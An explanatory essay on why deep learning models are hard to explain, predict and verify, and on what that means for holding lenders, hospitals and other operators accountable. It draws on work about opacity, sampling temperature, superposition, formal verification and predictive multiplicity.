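# Why deep learning models are hard to explain and predict, and what that means for accountability

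## What accountability asks of a deep learning system

A deep learning model is a computer program that turns an input into an output using a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure has adjusted on examples. Programmers write the training procedure but not the weights, and they mostly cannot interpret the weights either. A developer can look up any weight and still have no idea why the model rated one loan applicant as a bad risk. This is usually called opacity, a given person's inability to understand why a system produced its output. Secrecy is only one of its several causes. Many models are also hard to predict because the software around them picks the output partly at random, so the same question can get two different answers.

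Lenders, hospitals and courts use statistical models to inform decisions about people, so the difficulty of explaining and predicting models matters much more than it would if they only recommended films. When one of these decisions goes wrong, somebody will want to know who is accountable.

### Who answers, for what, and to whom

Joshua Kroll's *Accountability in Computer Systems* (2020), a chapter of an Oxford handbook on the ethics of AI, defines accountability as a relationship in which one party must answer to another for certain outcomes, and the other can attach consequences to the answer. The party owed the answer is the overseer, which can be a court, a regulator, an auditor, or the person subject to the decision. A demand for accountability is vague until someone specifies who must answer, for what, and to which overseer.

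The "for what" can differ between overseers, as Kroll illustrates with a credit score. One overseer may ask whether the score tracks the risk of default, which an engineer can settle with data. Another may ask whether the lender could defend the score in litigation. A third may ask whether the spread of risk that the score describes is morally acceptable, which engineering cannot settle.

Kroll holds that the party that answers must be a person or an organisation, because only those can bear blame or a duty, and that the machine is only the thing the records describe. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, reports a different view from the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who hold that a program can be accountable without being responsible, since people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. But deleting a model does little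 for an applicant who was wronged, and it leaves the lender free to install another. Kroll's usage is better for working out who owes what to whom.

Even when a failure is fully understood, there may be no individual who answers for it. Kroll opens with the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996. Thirty-seven seconds after launch, a subroutine crashed while trying to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit format too small to hold it. The rocket swung off course and destroyed itself, at a direct loss of about $370 million. Investigators could follow every step. The subroutine, which engineers had carried over from the Ariane 4, served no purpose after lift-off. Yet no individual or team took direct responsibility, because programmers, designers, testers and managers could each have caught the error but had each looked only at their own part. The European Space Agency did answer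 for the loss as an organisation, and engineering practice changed as a result. The gap in responsibility arose because the project had not clearly assigned beforehand who would answer for which part, not because the system was opaque.

Kroll's remaining ingredient is records. An overseer who arrives after the event needs to know how the organisation built the system and what the system did. The records must be accurate and unaltered, and the overseer must be able to verify both without relying on the word of the party under review. Accountability also requires someone to read the records and act on them.

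Engineers have traditionally preferred to write down a rule, build the system to follow it, and check before use that it does. This is harder with deep learning, because developers use it for tasks where they cannot write the rule down (nobody has managed to define by hand which patterns of pixels make a cat), and the training procedure settles the details. Kroll admits that a rule produced this way escapes the basic scrutiny that engineers and policymakers give to a rule they have drafted themselves. Accountability therefore depends more on review after the fact, which does not need a general rule. In lecture slides, Kroll (2020) notes that an overseer can judge on the facts of a situation, while the accountable party acts freely, subject to its own guess about what the overseer will accept.

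Lechterman is more reserved about how far this can go. He argues that accountability works only if the parties broadly agree on the terms, including the standard that applies, and the accountable party can give an account on those terms. In his view, accountability mainly checks compliance with standards people have already settled and cannot supply those standards itself. Kroll thinks that people who disagree about what is fair may still agree on a process for deciding particular cases. Both can be right, since a judge may work out the standard during a case. But the judge needs a standard by the time of judgement, and cannot get it from a log file.

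Deep learning causes trouble for Lechterman's second condition. He says that unintelligible decisions get in the way of giving and receiving accounts, but that documentation and technical checks can stand in for explanation to some degree. To judge how far they can, one has to know what happens between the input and the output.

### From weights to an output

The software first turns the input, such as a loan application or a sentence, into a list of numbers. The first layer of the network multiplies these by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. Each later layer does the same with the results of the layer before it, and the last layer produces a raw score for each possible output. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, call these scores logits and give the standard way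 of turning them into probabilities, the softmax function. It raises *e* to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to one.

Training sets the weights. For a language model, the procedure takes a stretch of real text, looks up the probability *p* that the model gave to the word that actually came next, and counts −log *p* as the loss. The loss is 0.51 if the model gave the right word a probability of 0.6, and 2.30 if it gave it only 0.1. The procedure then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Developers afterwards adjust the weights further by training the model on instructions and on people's preferences between answers, but nobody writes down a reason for a particular weight at any stage.

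A classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, usually needs only a threshold to turn its score into a decision. Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a 0.37 probability of default, and the lender refuses everyone above 0.30. The lender refuses this applicant, and will do so again tomorrow if the score is the same. An overseer can ask the person who chose the 0.30 threshold to explain it, but nobody chose the 0.37 score, which the model computed.

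A language model must also pick a next word (strictly a token, which may be only part of a word), add it to the text and repeat the process. The software commonly does this by sampling, which means picking at random according to the probabilities the model assigns. Suppose an insurer's model has written "This claim looks" and assigns probabilities of 0.6 to "genuine", 0.3 to "incomplete" and 0.1 to "fraudulent". Over many runs with the same weights and the same claim, about one in ten will continue with "fraudulent".

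Temperature is the setting that controls how far sampling strays from the most probable word. The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying the softmax. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power of one over the temperature, then rescaling the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, the power is two, so probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives the second row below.

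| Temperature | "genuine" | "incomplete" | "fraudulent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

A temperature of zero is a convention for always taking the most probable word, since the formula can't actually divide by zero. Jurafsky and Martin call this greedy decoding. It is deterministic, so the same model with the same context and the same probabilities will give exactly the same text. They add that developers rarely use it with large language models because the text is generic and repetitive. The randomness is therefore a choice developers make to get better writing.

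Small differences also build up. At a temperature of 1, two runs on the insurance claim produce the same next word only 46 per cent of the time (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01). Each chosen word becomes part of the context for the next, so a different word early on changes all the probabilities that follow. If the most likely word at each step of a ten-word answer had a probability of 0.6, sampling would choose it all ten times in about six of every thousand runs.

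An overseer cannot always get round this by setting the temperature to zero, because some current models don't let outsiders do so. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, documents that Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the temperature setting without reporting an error. *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, reproduces an error message that rejects the setting for that family. *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, another thread there, lists an exception: GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature when its reasoning mode (in which the model writes out working before it answers) is off. A reseller's notes and users' posts are thin evidence of what the companies themselves can do. A developer may well keep controls that its customers lack, in which case the party that has to answer for the system can rerun it in ways that the overseer cannot.

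### Four abilities that come apart

People who complain that an AI system is a black box may have any of several things in mind. An overseer could want to

- explain an output, which means saying what caused it in terms a person can follow;
- predict an output, which means saying beforehand what the system will do with a particular input;
- reproduce an output, which means running the past computation again and getting the same result;
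- verify the procedure, which means establishing that the output came from the procedure the operator claims to have used.

It is tempting to assume that these stand or fall together. They do not, and a random number generator is the easiest place to see it. Take the rule "multiply the last number by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16". Starting from 7, it gives 6, 1, 8, 11 and so on. A schoolchild can read this rule and explain every number in the list. But someone who does not know the starting number, the seed, cannot say what the first output will be. Give that person the seed and both prediction and reproduction become trivial. (In this toy version one output gives away the rest, a weakness that generators built for security avoid.)

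A neural network's behaviour can be easy to predict but hard to explain. A good language model asked for the capital of France will say Paris, today and next week, at any ordinary sampling temperature. Anyone can predict that answer, though perhaps nobody can trace how the weights lead to it. We accept something similar in people. Kroll observes that describing an official's decision in terms of neurons would be too complex to mean anything, and that bureaucracies instead produce selective explanations that their audience can use. The comparison has a limit, because someone who shares most of an official's concepts can at least question the official.

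Reproducing an output does not explain it. With the weights, the input and a record of the random choices, an operator could in principle replay a sampled answer word for word. This would show an overseer that the record is genuine, but not why "fraudulent" had a probability of 0.1. Reproducing a computation can also repeat a mistake. On the Ariane 5, the standby guidance computer crashed at almost the same time as the active one because both were running the same computation.

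Verification is the least familiar of the four, and Kroll illustrates it with a computerized lottery. The code is short and easy to understand. The draw must be unpredictable, and its random choices must not be repeatable. But reading the code does not protect players, because a dishonest operator could run a correct program many times in private and publish the run in which a friend wins. Players need proof that every entry had an equal chance, that nobody added extra entries, and that the operator did not choose the published result from several runs. Kroll considers this difficult but feasible with modern computer science.

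Another of Kroll's cases suggests that explanation is still necessary. Researchers built a model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and it rated patients with asthma as lower risk, although doctors knew they were at higher risk. The hospital had been sending asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. The model had learned that they died less often, but not that the treatment was the reason. Even if an overseer had predicted the low scores, reproduced them and verified that the right program had computed them, a hospital that used them to decide whom to send home would have put patients in danger. To recognize that danger, someone had to know why the scores were low.

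Good test results would not have revealed it either if the test cases came from the same hospital. Aggregate performance is how well a system does on average over many cases. Individual predictability is how reliably someone can say in advance what the system will do in one case. A model that reads 95 scans in 100 correctly has good aggregate performance even if nobody can say which five it will get wrong, while a model that calls every scan healthy is perfectly predictable but useless. Training reduces average loss, so it is designed to improve aggregate performance, even though a patient or loan applicant is affected by the result in a single case.

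Suppose an applicant asks a lender to account for a score from a model nobody can interpret. If the lender owes an explanation of what caused the score, it may be wrong to use such a model at all, and Lechterman notes that some scholars draw this conclusion for high-stakes decisions. If it owes only proof that it applied the same tested procedure to everyone, it can continue using the model but must keep much better records. Which of the four abilities does accountability need?

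## Why full access to a model does not explain its behaviour

Suppose the lender gives the applicant's lawyer full access to the model, including the training code, the data, the weights and a computer to run them on, and the lawyer hires an engineer who can read all of it. The engineer can recompute the score of 0.37 almost immediately and list every multiplication that went into it. But she probably still won't be able to say what about the applicant led to 0.37 rather than 0.27, which would have got him the loan.

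Disclosure does remove some kinds of opacity, though, so it helps to separate them.

### What disclosure removes

Writers on opacity usually start from a 2016 paper by Jenna Burrell, which distinguishes three causes: secrecy, a lack of technical skill in the reader, and a mismatch between how a model computes and how people reason. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) calls these intentional, illiterate and intrinsic opacity. It adds unwitting opacity, which arises when the people who build and run a system don't think to record facts that an overseer will later need. It also borrows two kinds from research on how too much visibility can make an organisation harder to understand.

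| Kind of opacity | Cause | Effect of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | The operator conceals details, often for commercial reasons | Removes it |
| Illiterate | The reader lacks the technical skill | Helps if someone with the skill does the reading |
| Intrinsic | The computation does not match human reasoning | Leaves it in place |
| Unwitting | Nobody thought to record the relevant facts | None, since there is nothing to disclose |
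| Strategic | The operator deliberately presents the facts in an inaccessible way | More of the same makes it worse |
| Inadvertent | The operator does so without meaning to | More of the same makes it worse |

The last column is an inference from the causes. Cobbe and colleagues claim only that good record-keeping could substantially address the intentional and unwitting kinds. They mention an applicant in Australia who could not find out how a system had calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to a third party and was protected intellectual property. A court order could in principle fix that, but it could not recover a lender's reason for choosing a threshold of 0.30 if nobody wrote the reason down and the person who chose the threshold has left.

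Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who doesn't know and whether they could find out. Under shallow opacity, an applicant doesn't know why the bank refused him, but the bank could find out. Under standard or "black box" opacity, the bank's own experts don't know either, and may not be able to find out even with further research. Under deep opacity, experts cannot possibly know. Müller's examples of deep opacity concern data, such as the impossibility of guaranteeing that an anonymised dataset will stay anonymous, since someone may later combine it with another dataset or invent a better method of analysis. He puts the workings of neural networks under standard opacity, which leaves open how much of it research might eventually remove.

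In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue that virtually every system trained on large datasets is opaque both in practice, because it has too many weights and connections for people to examine, and in principle, meaning that nobody can understand it. The claim about practice is convincing, especially since developers may retrain a model before anyone has finished reviewing the previous version. The claim about principle is weaker than it sounds, because one of the reasons they accept for calling a system opaque in principle is that the relevant mathematics may not be known yet, and it could still be discovered.

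### A function that nobody specified

When a conventional program refuses a loan, an engineer can usually find the line of code responsible. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) points out that this doesn't work for machine learning, because the source code contains only the method of learning and not the rule that the method found. The weights do contain the rule, but in a form that is hard to interpret.

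*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) describes deep learning as an automated search for a function that approximates whatever process generated the data. In a simple scoring formula, a lender might add 0.05 to an applicant's estimated risk for each missed payment and subtract 0.01 for each year in the same job. Each number is attached to a fact about the applicant, and anyone can see what it does. In a deep network, by contrast, people assign meanings only to the inputs and outputs. The loss depends only on the outputs, so nothing in training makes the numbers in between match concepts that people use.

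A network can therefore spread a feature over many neurons (the numbers that a layer computes) and use the same neurons for several features at once. Researchers call this superposition when a layer stores more features than it has neurons.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and needs to keep track of three features of an applicant: a missed payment, self-employment and a recent change of address. There aren't enough neurons for each feature to have its own. But the values of two neurons can be drawn as a point on a flat sheet of paper, and the network can give each feature a direction on that sheet. If it spaces them evenly, 120 degrees apart, the directions are

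- missed payment: (1, 0)
- self-employment: (−0.5, 0.87)
- change of address: (−0.5, −0.87)

The next layer reads a feature by multiplying the value of each neuron by the matching number in the feature's direction and adding the results. When a missed payment is the only feature that applies to an applicant, the neurons hold (1, 0). The reading for a missed payment is correctly 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. The reading for self-employment is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and the reading for a change of address is also −0.5, though neither applies. Each of the three features produces this reading on the other two because their directions are 120 degrees apart, and the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. The network can remove these false readings with a non-linear function that replaces negative numbers with zero, which leaves 1, 0 and 0.

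The cleaning only works if the features rarely occur together:

| Features present | Values of the two neurons | Missed payment reading | Self-employment reading | Change of address reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Missed payment and self-employment | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An applicant with all three features looks exactly like an applicant with none. If applicants with all three were rare in the training data, the mistake would hardly affect the average loss, so training might well leave it in place.

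The engineer can see the two neurons but doesn't have the list of directions. The first neuron holds 1 after a missed payment and −0.5 after either of the other features, so it doesn't stand for anything she has a word for, and neither does the second. She also doesn't know how many features there are or what each direction represents. Real layers often have thousands of neurons, which leaves room for many directions that are nearly at right angles. Any two features then interfere with each other less, but there are far more pairs of features that can interfere. Researchers have recovered some of these directions from real models, but nobody has a complete list for a large model.

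### Watching the training run

An overseer who cannot read a model's finished weights may also be unable to understand them by following how training produced them. Stein and Raidl (2026) argue in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that training is opaque even to researchers who have the algorithm, settings, data and code. They call this learning opacity and attribute it to three properties of training.

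The first property is sensitivity to the starting point. Developers draw the initial weights at random from some distribution, and a modest change in that distribution can have a large effect. In one experiment that Stein and Raidl cite, a network trained successfully with one distribution but failed to train at all with another that differed in a single parameter. They illustrate this kind of sensitivity with a formula from population biology that multiplies *x* by 1 − *x* and then by 4, with each result used as the next *x*. Ten repetitions give 0.530 when *x* starts at 0.51 and 0.996 when it starts at 0.52. The initial difference of 0.01 grows to almost 0.47, even though nothing in the formula is random.

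Training also involves feedback. Each step changes a weight in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, but the slope depends on the current values of the other weights, which are all changing too. An engineer therefore can't identify simple causes and effects by following one weight by itself.

A trained model's behaviour also depends on its training data and the order in which it receives them. Stein and Raidl describe an experiment in which researchers altered one training image so slightly that a person comparing the two datasets by eye would see no difference. The retrained model reversed its predictions on 16 of 30 test images.

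Stein and Raidl conclude that some of this opacity may be irreducible, because removing these properties would fundamentally change how the systems learn. Their evidence better supports a narrower claim, that people cannot anticipate what training will do. They can still sometimes explain its effects afterwards. The researchers in the image experiment knew what had caused the 16 reversals because they had trained the model with and without the altered image and compared the results. An overseer who wants to know whether a batch of old loan records caused a refusal could ask for the same comparison, but each such question may require a whole new training run.

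### Why reading and testing leave gaps

An overseer may not care how a model works as long as someone can guarantee what it will do. Software engineers have two ways to find out what a program will do, and Kroll and colleagues explain the limits of both.

Static analysis means examining a program without running it. It can show what data the program takes in, and sometimes prove that it will never do a certain thing, but it misses a lot even in ordinary software. Heartbleed, a flaw that put most internet users at risk, was a common programming error in code that anyone could read. It went unnoticed for two years, and even the best automated tools missed it. Static analysis also reveals little about how a program interacts with its surroundings. A program that uses the time of day to start its random number generator will behave differently on every run, and a reader can't learn from the code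 what time a particular run began.

Dynamic testing means running the program on chosen inputs and looking at the results. It shows what the program does, but only for the inputs tested. For example, an auditor may submit pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and find that the scores match in every pair. The program could still give different scores to the two applications in an untested pair, even if that pair differs only slightly from one the auditor has tried.

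Reading a system's code and testing it are more informative together than separately. If the code contains the rule "refuse anyone with an income below £15,000", an analyst can read the rule, test one applicant with an income below £15,000, and infer the result for everyone else below that threshold. A deep network has no such rule to read, so the analyst cannot easily tell which inputs the network will treat alike.

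Kroll and colleagues also cite a theoretical limit, Rice's theorem. The mathematician H. G. Rice proved that, for any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. His proof rests on Alan Turing's earlier result that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will eventually finish or run forever.

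For example, a perfect checker for the property "refuses at least one applicant" cannot exist. If it did, we could use it to determine whether any given program P finishes, and Turing proved that no method can do this for every program. We would write a lending program that first runs P and then, if P finishes, refuses the applicant. This program refuses somebody if P finishes and nobody if P runs forever, so checking it for the property would show whether P finishes.

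### Where the theorem stops and size takes over

Rice's theorem rules out any single method that works for all programs. It does not prove that neural networks are unknowable, although people sometimes cite it as if it did. An overseer is usually concerned with one particular model, and Kroll and colleagues stress that testing can establish specific facts about restricted classes of programs.

A neural network with a limit on the length of its input always finishes after a number of steps that anyone can calculate in advance. Because a computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, the network has finitely many possible inputs and outputs, which makes it a finite function. In principle, one could write it out as an enormous table with a row for each input, and answer any question about its behaviour by going through the rows. If the software samples its outputs, each row would give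 the probability of each possible output instead of a single answer.

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines where this boundary lies for transformer encoders, text-classifying networks related to today's language models. The question is whether an algorithm can always determine if an encoder accepts at least one input. Many practical questions have this form, such as whether any message containing a given set of suspicious words can get past a spam filter. The paper proves that no algorithm can always answer this question for idealised encoders with no limit on text length. An algorithm does exist if the length is limited, or if each number has a fixed number of bits, as in real computers, but it may take impractically long. In the hardest cases the paper identifies, the running time of any such algorithm grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's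 size. These limits apply to fully automatic methods that always give a correct answer, and not to methods that sometimes answer "don't know".

The argument from finiteness is also weaker for an AI agent, meaning a model that software runs repeatedly with access to tools and files. With no limit on steps or storage, the whole system is much closer to a general program, and Rice's theorem becomes relevant again.

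For a single pass through a model, a table of every possible input and its output is too large to build in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 50,000^100, or about 10^470, possible inputs of exactly 100 words. A computer that had tested a billion inputs per second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10^27. Most of the inputs are gibberish, but if only ten words made sense at each position, there would still be 10^100 texts to test. Even a loan form with twenty fields, each with a hundred possible values, allows 10^40 different applications.

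### Proving things without trying every input

Mathematicians prove facts about infinitely many numbers without checking each one, and it might be possible to prove facts about a network's behaviour without testing every input. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) did this for some small networks in *Reluplex*.

The networks used a common non-linear function, the ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged (on) and turns a negative one into zero (off). Once it is fixed which ReLUs are on and which are off, the network reduces to linear equations, and a standard algorithm, the simplex method, can quickly determine whether any input within a given range leads to a forbidden output. But a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2^300 on-off combinations, about 10^90, which is too many to check one by one.

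Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete. A proposed answer to such a problem is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) found and repaired flaws in the original proof, and showed that the problem is this hard even for networks with a single layer, so the difficulty does not come from depth alone.

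A problem that is hard in the worst case can still be manageable in many actual cases. The Reluplex algorithm fixes a ReLU as on or off only when necessary, and Katz and colleagues often found that fixing about 10 per cent of them made it unnecessary to fix the rest. They tried it on a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which had 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. Each network took in five numbers about the positions and speeds of two aircraft and scored five possible instructions, such as "clear of conflict" or "strong left". Developers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but this could not rule out a bad instruction in an encounter they had not simulated.

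Katz and colleagues proved that none of the 42 networks they tested on this point would report "clear of conflict" in specified situations with another aircraft directly ahead. They proved a different property for 41 networks in about 110 hours of total computing time, but the algorithm ran out of time on the other four. In another case, after about 11 hours, the algorithm found an input on which a network gave advice inconsistent with the table the network was meant to replace. The developers could then retrain that network. Katz and colleagues admit that rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic keep these results from being strict proofs.

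These figures are from 2017, and researchers have continued to develop the method. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for example, adapts it to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. But a system with five inputs is far smaller than a language model. The method also needs a precise statement of what the system must never do. Katz and colleagues could give one for the aircraft, but a lender who wants proof that a model never treats an applicant unfairly must first define "unfairly" as a formula.

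Where a proof is possible, it guarantees some of a network's behaviour without explaining it. The aircraft's operator can know that the network will never give the all-clear in those situations without knowing how it detects danger. That guarantee would be enough for some overseers.

### Opaque to whom, and about what?

The opacity of deep learning models is arguably overstated. Duede notes that deep networks are fully transparent in a mathematical sense, since anyone with access can inspect every weight and compute every step. Kroll and colleagues add that nobody deploys a computer system that is a total mystery. Müller treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system. He cites the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who defines a process as opaque to someone at a given time if that person does not then know everything relevant to judging it. On this view, whether a model is opaque depends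 on the person and their purpose.

This is right, and it makes a practical difference to the applicant. With full access, his engineer can answer several questions exactly. She can find out whether the model received his postcode. She can change one missed payment to none, run the model again, and see whether the score drops below 0.30. She can confirm that the weights he received really do produce 0.37 from his application. None of this requires her to understand what any neuron represents. (It also leaves plenty unanswered. A model that never receives a postcode may still work out roughly where someone lives from other facts.)

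Some uses of a model don't require an explanation of its behaviour. Duede describes mathematicians who suspected a link between the geometric and algebraic properties of knots. They trained a network to predict one from the other, and it was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. They then identified the three geometric quantities that contributed most to its accuracy and used these to formulate a conjecture. The network's opacity did no harm, because they had to justify the conjecture with mathematics rather than with the network. Duede thinks opacity becomes a problem when people treat the output itself as something that needs justifying, or base a high-stakes decision on it.

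A lender who refuses everyone with a score above 0.30 bases the refusal on the score alone. The lender could instead use the score only to select files for an employee to review. If she then decided on grounds she could state and defend, and did not simply defer to the score, the refusal would rest on her reasons, even though the model would be just as opaque.

Müller also argues that people who ask why a decision was made usually want a justification, which even a complete list of causes may not contain. If the engineer decoded the network and found that a recent move had raised the applicant's score, the lender would still have to justify treating the move as a sign of risk. Cobbe and colleagues observe that the problem often lies outside the model, in the purpose an organisation uses it for or in the assumptions behind its design. The pneumonia model rated asthma patients as low risk because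 of how the hospital had treated them, and an expert who read every weight correctly might still have needed a doctor to explain that.

The dissenters' argument helps least with cases that have not come up yet. The engineer can run the model on any application she is given, but she cannot run it on all 10^40 possible ones, and for a large model she is unlikely to have a proof that covers them. So developers test a sample of cases and report how often the model was right, and the lender relies on that accuracy rate when it scores the next applicant.

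## How a model can be best on average and still uncertain for one person

The lender's accuracy rate is an average over many past applicants. Even if that rate is as high as possible, the lender may learn little from it about whether the model is right about the next applicant. This is partly because people with identical forms can go on to behave differently. Several equally accurate models can also give the same person different answers, so his result depends on which one the lender happened to install.

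### The lowest error anyone could reach

Training lowers a model's average loss on past examples, but the developer wants to lower its expected loss, which is the average over all the cases the model might meet, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a wrong prediction counts as a loss of 1 and a right one as 0, and an applicant with certain details repays with probability *p*. Predicting repayment is then wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and predicting default is wrong with probability *p*. The best possible classifier picks the likelier outcome, so its probability of error is the smaller of the two. The average of that smaller probability over all applicants is the irreducible error, the lowest expected loss any classifier can reach.

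Suppose 1,000 applicants give identical answers on their forms and each has a 0.7 chance of repaying, independently of the others. The best prediction for each is repayment, and a lender who approves them all will be right about 700 times. The standard deviation of the number who repay is the square root of 1,000 × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 14.5, so in 95 per cent of such groups between roughly 672 and 728 people will repay. The lender can plan its finances around that range. But each approval has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, and nothing on the forms distinguishes the 300 or so who will default from everyone else.

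Refusing 300 people because about 300 will default doesn't help. A lender who picked them at random would make only about 580 correct decisions, about 490 among the 700 approvals and 90 among the 300 refusals.

A model that outputs a probability has the same limit. Credit models can be trained on the same logarithmic loss as language models. If a model gives each of these applicants a 0.7 chance of repaying, its average loss is 0.61. The loss rises to 0.76 if the model predicts 0.9 and to 0.69 if it predicts 0.5. Training therefore pushes the model towards 0.7, which matches the share of the group that repays but doesn't show which applicants will.

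Real lenders weigh the two mistakes differently. Refusing everyone with a default probability above 0.30 makes sense if a default costs the lender 7/3 as much as turning away a customer who would have repaid, since 0.3 × 7 equals 0.7 × 3. A different cost ratio would move the threshold and change the mix of mistakes, but it wouldn't eliminate them.

How much error is irreducible also depends on what the lender knows. Suppose it asks the 1,000 applicants for payslips, which split them into 500 people with a 0.95 chance of repaying and 500 with a 0.45 chance. If the lender counts both kinds of mistake equally, it should now approve the first 500 and refuse the rest, and it will make about 250 mistakes instead of 300. An overseer can't reasonably blame a lender for failing to foresee what it couldn't infer from the application forms, but can ask why it never requested payslips.

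### One draw from a perfect language model

The same reasoning applies to text. Suppose the insurer's model has exactly the right probabilities for the word after "This claim looks", so that it gives "fraudulent" a probability of one in ten and one real file in ten continues that way. Training can't improve on those probabilities, and the average loss is still 0.90. A longer context would narrow the possibilities, but usually not to a single word. So even if a model matched the distribution of human text perfectly, the software would still draw one continuation at random.

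If one output in 1,000 is bad, a million outputs will contain about 1,000 bad ones, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 938 to 1,062. The developer can forecast the number of complaints, but nobody can say beforehand which outputs will cause them. This calculation assumes every output carries the same risk, but bad outputs probably cluster around certain kinds of request. A developer who finds a cluster can warn users about it or train the model further. Setting the temperature to zero removes random sampling, but where the most probable answer is wrong, the model will give that wrong answer every time.

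Predictions about new models have a similar gap. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that developers could use smaller models to forecast a larger model's average loss quite well, but not which specific abilities it would have. In one of their examples, small models could barely add three-digit numbers, while a much larger one did it fairly well.

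### Equally accurate models that disagree

Often, many models tie for best on average but give different answers about some of the same people, which is called predictive multiplicity.

If two models each give 1,000 people one of two possible answers, and each gets 100 wrong, then exactly one model is wrong whenever they disagree. They can therefore disagree about at most 200 people, which happens if they have no mistakes in common, and they never disagree if they make the same 100 mistakes. An overseer who knows only that both error rates are 10 per cent can infer only that the models disagree about between 0 and 20 per cent of people.

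*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) proves a general version of this. If the best model has an error rate of *R*, and a competitor's error rate is at most ε higher, the two can disagree on at most 2*R* + ε of cases. Less accurate models can therefore disagree on more cases, and predictions about people's futures tend to have high error rates.

They also give a small example with 100 people in four groups of 25, defined by two yes-or-no features. The outcome occurs only for people with exactly one of the features. The models are linear, meaning that they add up points for each feature and compare the total with a threshold. No linear model can get all four groups right, but four different ones can get three groups right:

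| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Actual outcome | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No | No | No | **Yes** |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | **Yes** | No | No | No |

Each model is 75 per cent accurate (mistakes are in bold), and any two models disagree about 50 people. Marx and colleagues define discrepancy as the largest share of predictions that could change if a developer swapped the chosen model for a competitor. In this example, the discrepancy is 50 per cent. They define ambiguity as the share of people who would get a different answer from at least one competitor. That is 100 per cent here, so everyone's prediction depends on which model the developer chooses.

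A model that could combine the two features would classify all 100 people correctly, so this multiplicity comes from using models that are too simple. More flexible models don't always remove it, because they can fit the same data in more ways. In Stein and Raidl's example, slightly altering one training image is enough to turn one flexible model into another.

### How many people it affects

Marx and colleagues measured multiplicity on eight datasets recording whether US defendants and prisoners were later rearrested or failed to appear in court. For each dataset, they found the linear model with the lowest training error they could reach. Then, for each person, they searched for the most accurate linear model that gave that person the opposite prediction. If that model's error rate was within one percentage point of the best model's, they counted the person as ambiguous.

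Predictions were ambiguous for between 4 and 53 per cent of people, depending on the dataset. In a dataset drawn from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool used in American courts, the figure was 44 per cent, and replacing the best model with a single near-equal one could change 17 per cent of predictions. Because the best model was wrong about a third of the time, the share of changed predictions could in theory have been as high as about 66 per cent. In the COMPAS data on violent crime, predictions were ambiguous for 72.9 per cent of African-Americans, compared with 37.2 per cent of white people.

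A developer who doesn't search thoroughly will miss most of this ambiguity. When Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 models in an ordinary way, by varying the settings of a standard method, they found an ambiguity of only 10 per cent in the dataset where the full search had found 44 per cent. Adding another criterion doesn't always single out one model either. When they looked for the model with the smallest gap in accuracy between African-Americans and everyone else, 102 models were still practically level.

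Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, changed the data instead of searching for dissenting models. They drew 101 new training sets at random from the original one, trained a model on each, and compared the models' predictions for the same people. Their measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two of the models, picked at random, agree about a person. If *a* models predict one outcome and *b* the other, it is

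1 − 2*ab* / (101 × 100).

The value is 1 if all 101 models give the same prediction and 0.495 if they split 51 to 50. A value below 0.7 means at least 19 models differ from the majority.

On COMPAS, with models built from many decision trees, about half the people scored below 0.7. Nearly a quarter scored close to 0.5, so for them choosing a model was like tossing a coin. On a widely used income dataset, most people scored above 0.9. How arbitrary a model's answers are depends a good deal on the task.

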